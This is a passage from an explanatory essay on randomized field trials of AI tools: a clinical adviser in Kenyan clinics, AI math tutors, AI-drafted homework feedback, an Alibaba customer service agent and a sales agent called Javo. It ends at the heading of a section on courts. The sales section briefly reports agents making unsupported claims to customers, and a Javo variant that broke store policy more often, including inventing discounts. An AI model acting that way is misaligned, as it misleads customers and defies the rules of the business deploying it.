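Expertise in a field does not seem to make forecasts more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but that expertise in a project's own field did not help. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the summary of an experiment in which students, faculty and policy practitioners forecast the results of a field trial. The forecasters were too optimistic, and telling some of them that a pilot study had found no effect did not change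 their predictions. Those who called themselves experts in the subject were especially reluctant to revise their views.

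## An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics: better-rated care, no detected change in outcomes

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool using both expert ratings and patient outcomes. Physicians who read the medical records preferred the care clinicians gave with the tool. Patient outcomes with and without the tool differed so little that chance could explain the difference.

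### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of Penda's patients. The tool, AI Consult, checks their work during the visit. Each time an officer completes a key part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medication, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model without the patient's name. It also sends instructions that summarize Kenyan guidelines and describe what Penda's clinics can offer.

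The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means it found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a critical concern and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer then decides whether to change anything. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anemia. AI Consult flagged the anemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

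AI Consult works only from what the officer types, so it can't detect a rash that nobody recorded. It also can't order a test or write a prescription, so it is an adviser rather than an agent in the sense used earlier.

In the first version, from 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they clicked it in 21.7% of visits over eight months and suggests that overconfidence kept some of them from asking for advice. Penda therefore made the 2025 version run automatically.

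### The 2025 study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Fifty-seven clinicians had it and 49 did not. This is cluster randomization, because all of one clinician's patients fall into the same group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports the results for 39,849 visits. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579, so the total probably contains an error.) The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

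A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, which began on March 1, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

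These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits, which implies that about 57% of visits had such an error without the tool and about 49% with it. By the same calculation, about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without the tool and 29% with it. The absolute rates are less reliable than the difference between the groups, because physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The raters didn't know which group a visit came from, so their disagreements should have affected both groups about equally.

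Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no outcome data. Rates of unplanned return visits to Penda were also similar, at 6.0% with the tool and 6.2% without it.

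Patients' behavior can be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients whose medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who got only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect some patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it.

### The 2026 trial

A second study, with patient outcomes as its main measure, began four days after the first ended. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had helped Penda develop the tool but had no part in designing or analyzing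 the study.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two family physicians, also unaware of the groups, reviewed each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve by discussion. The outcome still depended partly on expert judgment, but it started from what happened to patients after they left the clinic.

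Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for clinician and clinic, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and a ratio below 1 favors the AI group. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not detect an effect in either direction. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the adjusted result corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

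Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to the hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw figures show slightly more failures with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), while the adjusted figures show fewer. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw figures. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted result, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

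The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups went to different clinics. At Pipeline, the control group had 585 patients and the AI group 90. At Zimmerman, the control group had 401 and the AI group 1,088. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whatever the AI does. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can hide a benefit:

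| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is rare | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic where failure is common | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failure is common. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

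Each officer worked either with AI or without it, so no analysis could compare the same officer both ways. To adjust for clinician, the statistical model instead allows for some officers having more failures than others. This keeps a few busy officers from dominating the result, and it makes the interval reflect the differences among 103 officers instead of treating thousands of patients as independent.

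The adjusted estimate is the better guide to AI Consult's effect, but unlike a simple comparison of balanced groups, it depends on the statistical model. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI, but they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

### What the experts thought of the notes and alerts

In the same trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, again without knowing who had used AI. They rated the AI group higher on all three questions, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 for comprehensive notes (1.24 to 2.27). If 60% of the control group's records had earned a good rating, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 72% of the AI group's records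 did.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%. Someone with only these ratings would reasonably expect patients to do better with AI Consult.

### Most patients recovered anyway

In the control group, which did not have the adviser, about 98% of patients got through the 14 days without a treatment failure. A perfect adviser could therefore have prevented at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and some of those were probably unavoidable.

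In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits conducted without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better a week later. Many of the errors must have made little difference to how patients felt by then. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

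The two kinds of result are therefore compatible. Suppose treatment errors caused every failure in the control group, and AI Consult prevented 13% of them, as in the 2025 study. The number of failures avoided per 1,000 patients would be:

20 × 0.13 = 2.6

That is well inside the trial's range of 13 fewer to 1 more. The tool could have improved treatment as much as the physicians thought and still produced the trial's result.

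### Advice that officers did not follow

Of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel thought that 716 of these decisions were not clinically justified. Even if those include all 232 alerts that officers did not follow, officers had followed the advice at least in part in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. For example, an officer might add a missing diagnosis to the record but leave the wrong drug on the prescription.

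Officers also often ignored advice from the first version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked for advice. In 62% of them, the officers changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful guidance. They adopted 58% of the AI's harmful recommendations, at least in part, but took only 22% of the opportunities it gave them to reduce a risk. This contrast may be less alarming than it looks, because in most of the cases with major safety concerns, the AI's advice followed a mistake already in the officer's notes.

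Coaching seems to help. At the start of the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the control group, whose clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% after the coaching began, though clinicians had also gained experience and Penda had made the software faster.

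The 2026 trial included no incentives to follow the advice, so a more active rollout might have achieved more. But officers acted on most red alerts to some extent, so ignored advice can explain only part of the result.

The control group may also have learned from the tool. All the clinics had the first version in 2024, and some control officers had probably used the second version during the 2025 study. In that study, the share of the AI group's visits in which the first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. If officers kept those habits after losing access, the two groups would have been more alike.

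### Better notes or better care

The physicians on the panel judged whether a diagnosis was appropriate from the officer's written record of symptoms and findings, without seeing the patient. AI Consult had prompted officers to write more, and officers could also copy its suggestions into the record. A fuller note could therefore earn a better rating even if the patient got the same treatment.

By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the records, and its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have led clinicians to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

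The trial also measured specific actions, which depend less on how well a note reads:

| What officers did | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the right decision on antibiotics for a fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Prescribed a malaria drug without a positive test (share of malaria prescriptions) | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
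| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure in an adult | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Classified a patient as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Referred an eligible malnourished child to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

None of these results shows a clear improvement. Several are based on few patients, such as the 59 who got malaria drugs, so they could have missed a large effect. The blood pressure result is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 adults, and it makes a big increase in diagnoses unlikely.

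The only significant difference is that officers with AI classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had identified some of those patients as already having the disease. There is little support for this in the counts, since the analysis of treatment included 32 patients with diabetes in the AI group and 33 in the control group.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether physicians who only read the notes rate care differently from physicians who see the patient. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an AI model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterward rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Other physicians, based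 at a university and its teaching hospital, rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

The academic physicians preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of these conditions they detected. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

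Abaluck and colleagues point out that a review of records can check whether a plan fits the recorded facts, but not whether the health worker missed something. Their tool and health workers differed from Penda's, so the study can't show that the Kenyan ratings were misleading. It does show that blinded experts can favor AI-assisted notes when colleagues who know the patients see almost no difference in care.

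### A short trial with few failures

Fourteen days is long enough to see whether a fever or chest infection clears up, and 60% of the patients had a febrile or infectious illness. Treating high blood pressure helps mostly by preventing strokes and heart attacks years later, which a 14-day follow-up would miss. But a longer trial would find that benefit only if officers had diagnosed or treated more people for high blood pressure, and the blood pressure figures show no sign that they did. The short follow-up better explains why the trial might not have counted other benefits, such as catching a rare condition early.

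The number of patients was a more serious limitation. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for software that gives advice. They later wrote that failures had been rarer than expected, which limited precision, but the control group's rate was the 2.0% they had planned for. The main problem was that they had planned the trial around such a large effect. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

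The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence against serious overall harm from treatment failure and against a benefit much larger than the one it was designed to detect. It provides little evidence on whether AI Consult prevents a tenth of failures or none. The small number of preventable failures and the limited size of the trial are enough to explain the result. The Nigerian study and the prescribing figures suggest that the ratings may also have overstated how much care improved.

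### How much better process is worth

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult was safe, did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days, and probably has a modest benefit at most. They think the improvements in diagnoses and treatment plans are real, and that such gains may eventually help patients. In the University of Birmingham announcement, Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

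Others see less need to wait for proof of better outcomes. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up within two weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in a trial like Penda's.

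The tool's low cost is another reason to use it before its benefit is certain. The AI model cost about 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, each costs $8 to prevent. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, though the researchers did not plan that analysis in advance. These figures leave out clinicians' time and the cost of building and maintaining the software. The median visit was more than three minutes longer with AI Consult in the 2025 study, but lasted 11 minutes in both groups in the 2026 trial.

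The case for valuing a better process of care in itself is strongest when the improvement is useful even if the patient recovers no faster. A complete record helps the next clinician, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic protects other people by slowing the spread of resistance. The trial is good evidence that AI Consult improves records, but not that it improves prescribing, because it found no clear improvement in decisions about antibiotics.

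## Field trials of AI in teaching, customer service and sales

The Kenyan trial is unusual in having both blind expert ratings and outcome data for the same tool. Trials in schools, customer service and online shops often have good data on outcomes but weaker evidence about the quality of the AI's work. Their results range from clear gains to apparent harm. The trials differ in the AI systems they tested, how people used them, and what help was available without them.

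### AI tutors in two school systems

Two school trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors designed to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 48 math classes in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Students shared a device in pairs, and the teacher planned each lesson and led a discussion afterward.

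*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. It randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, an online practice program, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Students who were behind in math used it during their daily remedial sessions.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit randomized | 48 classes | 53 grades within schools |
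| Comparison | Ordinary math lessons | Usual remedial sessions, with other practice software in 14 of 18 schools |
| Outcome | Math test written and scored by an outside company | The district's regular math test |
| Effect of the offer, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) | 0.06 per school year (−0.01 to 0.13) |

A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a gain of 0.06 would move that student to about the 52nd.

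The first effect is four times as large as the second, but the difference of 0.20 has an interval from about −0.04 to 0.44, so chance could explain it. The effects are also measured in standard deviations from two very different groups of students.

Neither trial isolates the effect of the AI. The Gemini classes also got devices, a new lesson format and a technical assistant at each school, though teachers in both groups had the same training. In Tennessee, Khan Academy also matched exercises to each student's test results. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. They compare this with earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, which found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that practiced most efficiently, so practice alone could account for the whole gain.

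### Getting students to use a tutor

In Sierra Leone, the teacher decided when the class would use Gemini. Classes averaged about 15 hours, more than the 12 the researchers had requested. In Tennessee, practice took place in a compulsory session, but students could ignore the tutor, Khanmigo, and most usually did. Although 96% of students wrote to it at least once in the second year, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Only 14.5% of messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

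In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not write to the tutor noticeably more often. They still had to start the conversation themselves, whereas Penda's software gives advice without being asked. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but most students don't use it that way.

Encouragement from an adult may increase students' use of an AI program without raising their achievement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI literacy program in elementary schools. Nearly half of the students working alone never used it, despite having time set aside for it. A human tutor who focused on engagement raised use by one to four minutes a week, but Oreopoulos and Low note that achievement did not rise.

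More intensive support had a much larger effect in India. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports on schools that got help with protecting, supervising and monitoring time on Khan Academy. Weekly use rose from 7 to 47 minutes, and math scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Practice time cannot fully explain the gap with Tennessee, where assignment to Khan Academy added about 31 minutes a week. One possible reason is that Tennessee's control group spent the same sessions on other remedial math.

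Both school trials also produced larger estimated effects for students who took part fully. Google & Fab AI estimate that completing 12 hours with Gemini raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations. They also estimate a gain of 0.016 per hour, which implies only about 0.19 for 12 hours. The 0.38 estimate is close to the effect of being offered Gemini divided by 69%, the share of students who reached 12 hours. This calculation assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours, even those who completed 10, learned nothing from Gemini.

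Khan Academy's founder, Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers to focus on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of participation. That figure comes from the second year, when the effect of the offer was 0.084 and 61% of the treated group was still in remedial sessions at any given time:

0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14

Students left the sessions when their scores improved. If they kept some of what they had learned, the 0.14 estimate overstates the effect of taking part. The estimate also covers the whole program, in which most students received little AI tutoring.

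A fairer test of the tutor would give both groups the same practice but only one group the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by comparing AI help with standard practice software. The most promising results on a later test came when the AI was part of a routine that required students to master an exercise, but those gains were only marginally significant.

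### What students learn from AI tools

A larger trial also found a gain in learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters and tests AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes.

An AI tutor that makes practice too easy can lead students to hand in better work while learning less. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

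Student satisfaction can also be a poor guide to learning. In the 19-university trial, learning improved but course evaluations did not change, so a university that judged the tools by those evaluations would have missed the benefit.

### Experts' ratings of AI teaching

LearnLM is Google's project to improve AI for education. According to Google Cloud, raters "significantly preferred LearnLM for its pedagogical quality" after considering its guidance and correction of mistakes as well as its accuracy. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in UK schools in which a LearnLM model drafted a tutor's messages. Students did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, which is consistent with the ratings. But an expert tutor checked every message before sending it, so the trial is weaker evidence of how the model would do unsupervised.

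The team in Sierra Leone had another Gemini model classify the classroom conversations. It classified 76% of Gemini's messages as posing a guiding question and only 2% as giving a direct solution. No expert rated the conversations, though this sounds like good teaching. The researchers also could not check whether better conversations led to higher scores, because students shared devices.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between experts' preferences and learning. Students were randomly assigned to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. They took a practice version of the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, before and after. Those with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). Compared with human tutoring, the difference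 was −0.6 points (90% interval −2.2 to 1.0). The benefit of an AI tutor therefore depended on whether the student would otherwise have had a human one.

In a separate part of the study, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by different AI models and clearly preferred Anthropic's models, especially Opus. Students' reactions partly agreed, as they disputed fewer answers from the models whose practice problems the experts liked. Test scores showed no such clear winner. A different AI tutor came first in each of the seven areas of the exam, and Gemma 4 31B, one of the cheapest models, matched human tutors overall.

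The ratings may still have been right, because the study was too small to rank the tutors by learning. Students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each AI tutor taught roughly 150 sessions. Two tutors' average gains would have to differ by nearly 4 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. That is more than half the benefit of having an AI tutor over having none.

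StudentBench also guaranteed that students had an hour of tutoring, and the researchers dropped sessions in which students made little effort. Its results therefore describe the effect of tutoring on students who used it willingly, and that use was missing in Tennessee. A similar gap may exist at work. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials but 15% to 30% in field experiments. The studies covered different tasks, so real working conditions may explain only part of the difference.

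### AI-drafted feedback on homework

In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested AI as an assistant to teachers. In a university machine learning course, 11 teaching assistants graded homework from 88 students and could choose whether to add written comments. The researchers randomly selected half of 2,828 answers to individual questions. After grading each of these, the teaching assistant saw a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini model and could use, edit or ignore it.

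The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback from about 22% to 32%, an increase of 10.8 percentage points (95% interval 8.6 to 13.0). Assistants spent about 11 seconds more per answer at the feedback stage, partly because they wrote more comments and had to check the drafts. In about 4% of cases, the draft made them think they should have given a lower grade.

Three experts who taught or supervised the course then compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which came from the group with drafts. The comments in each pair were on answers to the same question with the same score. The experts preferred the comment from the AI-assisted group in 65 pairs, the other comment in 4, and neither in 36. They usually gave greater specificity as the reason, and about 85% of the preferences for AI-assisted comments were mild.

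Students, however, rated comments from both groups almost equally useful, with a difference of −0.01 on a five-point scale (interval −0.13 to 0.12). Experts saw two comments side by side, which makes small differences easier to notice, while students rated the comments they had received. Both comparisons also leave out answers that got no feedback. The drafts changed which answers got comments, so the two groups' comments may have come from different kinds of answers.

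The study did not measure learning. Its design would have made that difficult because each student's questions alternated between the two conditions. This allows a precise comparison of the assistants' behavior, but a student's final exam score would reflect both conditions. Assigning each student at random to one condition for the whole semester would make it easier to measure the effect on exams.

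### Customer service at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a customer service experiment with AI that acts more independently. The experiment ran from August 15 to 31, 2024, on Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, so the agent it tested is more than two years old. One of the researchers works at Alibaba. The agent could handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats.

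The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The agent wrote directly to customers with standard problems, and the supervising worker could take over at any time. Software also alerted the worker when a chat was going badly. Workers in both groups handled all other chats themselves.

| Change caused by the agent (95% interval) | Standard problems | Other chats | All chats |
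|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15% (−21 to −10) | −2% (−3 to 0) | −3% (−4 to −2) |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | +0.06 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Customers returning with the same issue within 7 days, in points | +2.3 (−0.6 to 5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) | +0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |

The intervals come from the paper's standard errors. The paper gives the first reduction in length as 16.8%, but this is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to a reduction of about 15%.

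Customers with standard problems got faster service but rated it lower. It is uncertain whether the agent solved fewer of their problems. The main analysis found no clear change in repeat contacts, but its interval includes an increase of 5 points, and a second analysis using hourly data found a significant increase. The ratings are also incomplete, since customers rated only 17% of chats.

Workers' other chats also improved as a side effect. With the agent taking some of the load, workers switched away from those chats less often. Alibaba could detect this because it randomized workers. If it had randomized individual chats, every worker would have had the agent's help part of the time, and both groups would have benefited.

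### When a human takes over

Wang and colleagues also looked at what happened when workers stepped in. They sorted the 11,069 chats that the agent began into four types and matched each chat with a similar one handled entirely by a worker in the control group.

| How the chat continued | Share of agent's chats | Length | Rating (95% interval) | Repeat contacts, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
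| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 (−1.04 to −0.68) | −0.6 (−2.4 to 1.2) |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 (−0.89 to −0.16) | −3.2 (−6.9 to 0.5) |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | +21% | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.17) | +0.4 (−1.4 to 2.2) |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 (−1.27 to −0.58) | +6.0 (1.9 to 10.1) |

The researchers conclude that humans can rescue a chat when the problem is technical, but often arrive too late when the customer is already upset. Workers also wrote fewer messages to customers who were upset and took less initiative in solving their problems. The initiative ratings came from an AI model and generally agreed with those of two human raters.

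The lottery does not prevent bias in these comparisons. Frustrated customers are likely to give low ratings no matter who helps them, and the researchers could not tell which customers in the control group would have become frustrated with the agent. The matched chats therefore probably included many easier customers, which would exaggerate the harm. An experiment could test the effect of timing by randomly varying how early the software alerts the worker.

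Multiplying each group's change in ratings by its share of chats suggests that chats the agent finished alone account for about two-thirds of the overall drop, compared with less than a fifth for chats with frustrated customers. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone were no more likely to return with the same issue, so they seem to have disliked the agent's manner even when it solved their problem.

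### Sales agents offline and on live websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an agent's score before deployment predicts its results in use. It compares a sales agent called Javo with GPT-5.2, a leading general-purpose model. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and many of the websites in the study came through Tannenbaum's own business network. The paper reports no study registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

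The offline test, SalesLLM, has each agent sell to an artificial customer, and software scores the conversation from 0 to 10. Human sellers completed part of the same test. The live trial then ran on 100 websites between May and September 2026 and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's own human chat staff instead.

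| | Javo | General-purpose model | Human sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 7.01 | 6.21 | 6.13 with 1–3 years' experience, 6.88 with 5 or more |
| Live chats in which the seller asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Javo's advantage in live conversion (95% interval) | – | +21.6% (16.9 to 26.3) | +0.5% (−5.0 to 6.0) |

Conversion here means the share of people who bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead after writing in the chat. Javo also brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than GPT-5.2 (95% interval 11.2 to 22.6), including visitors who never opened the chat. The offline test ranked the two agents correctly on both conversion and revenue. But the live trial compared only one pair of agents, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

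The offline test was less helpful for comparing Javo with people. The websites' chat staff, whose median time in the job was 25 months, sold as well as Javo. The offline test had seemed to suggest that Javo would outsell typical chat staff by a wide margin, because sellers with one to three years' experience scored about the same as the general-purpose model. The comparison is imperfect, since the staff were not the people tested offline and visitors may choose to write to a human for different reasons. Still, the real conversations were a better guide, because the human staff asked about needs as often as Javo did and far more often than GPT-5.2.

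An offline score also has no zero point: it cannot tell a shop whether either agent is better than none. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1 to 14.9). Combining this with its advantage over GPT-5.2 gives:

1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94

GPT-5.2 therefore appears to have brought in about 6% less revenue than no agent, a result the paper does not discuss. The calculation is rough, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. Even so, a shop that installed the best general-purpose model in the offline test might have gained nothing from it.

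Javo's 16.9% revenue advantage over GPT-5.2 is surprisingly large. Only 8% of visitors wrote to either agent, and the two looked identical until someone did, so the entire difference must come from that 8%. If chat users placed orders of the same size with both agents and were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo, they would have to account for about 78% of all revenue (16.9 ÷ 21.6). Larger orders could explain part of the gap, but the paper's prediction was an advantage of only 1% to 4%. An independent analysis of the data would be valuable.

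The paper is also inconsistent about its methods. It has an appendix on deviations from a "registered plan", though it claims no registration. The plan counted Javo as no worse than human staff if it fell up to 10% short, but the results use a limit of 7%. The conclusion holds under either limit because the interval's lower end is −5%.

### The customer's interest and the firm's

The outcomes measured in these trials benefit different people. A higher math score mainly benefits the student. A shorter service chat saves Alibaba money and may please a customer whose problem is solved, while repeat contacts take up time for both. Even a low rate of repeat contacts can mislead, because customers who give up in frustration also don't contact the company again.

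Revenue per visitor measures the benefit to the shop. It rises when an agent helps someone find the right sofa, but also when it persuades someone to buy a more expensive sofa than they need. Tannenbaum tracked some signs of harm to customers. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo, compared with 4.1% without an agent, and complaints were slightly lower with Javo. Auditors who did not know which seller had written the messages found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. These checks offer some reassurance about dishonest selling, but they would miss a customer who overspent and kept the purchase.

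Offline scores can have the same bias. A version of Javo trained without examples of what it must not do, such as invent discounts, scored slightly higher at selling (7.13) than the version that went live. On a separate test of following store policy, its success rate was 58%, compared with 73% for the live version. A company choosing by sales score alone would have picked the version more likely to break its rules.

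Measuring whether customers were well served takes more work than counting sales. A shop could ask a random sample of visitors from each group, a month later, whether they had found what they needed and would buy it again. The sample would need to include people who bought nothing, because for some of them the best advice was not to buy.

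## AI in the courts: filing records and trials under way

People without lawyers began using chatbots for legal help before any field trial had tested whether this improved their results. US federal courts record whether each side in a civil case has a lawyer and how the case ends, so researchers have searched those records for signs of AI use. They have found a large change in who sues, but have learned much less from the records about whether AI helps people win.

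### More people suing without a lawyer

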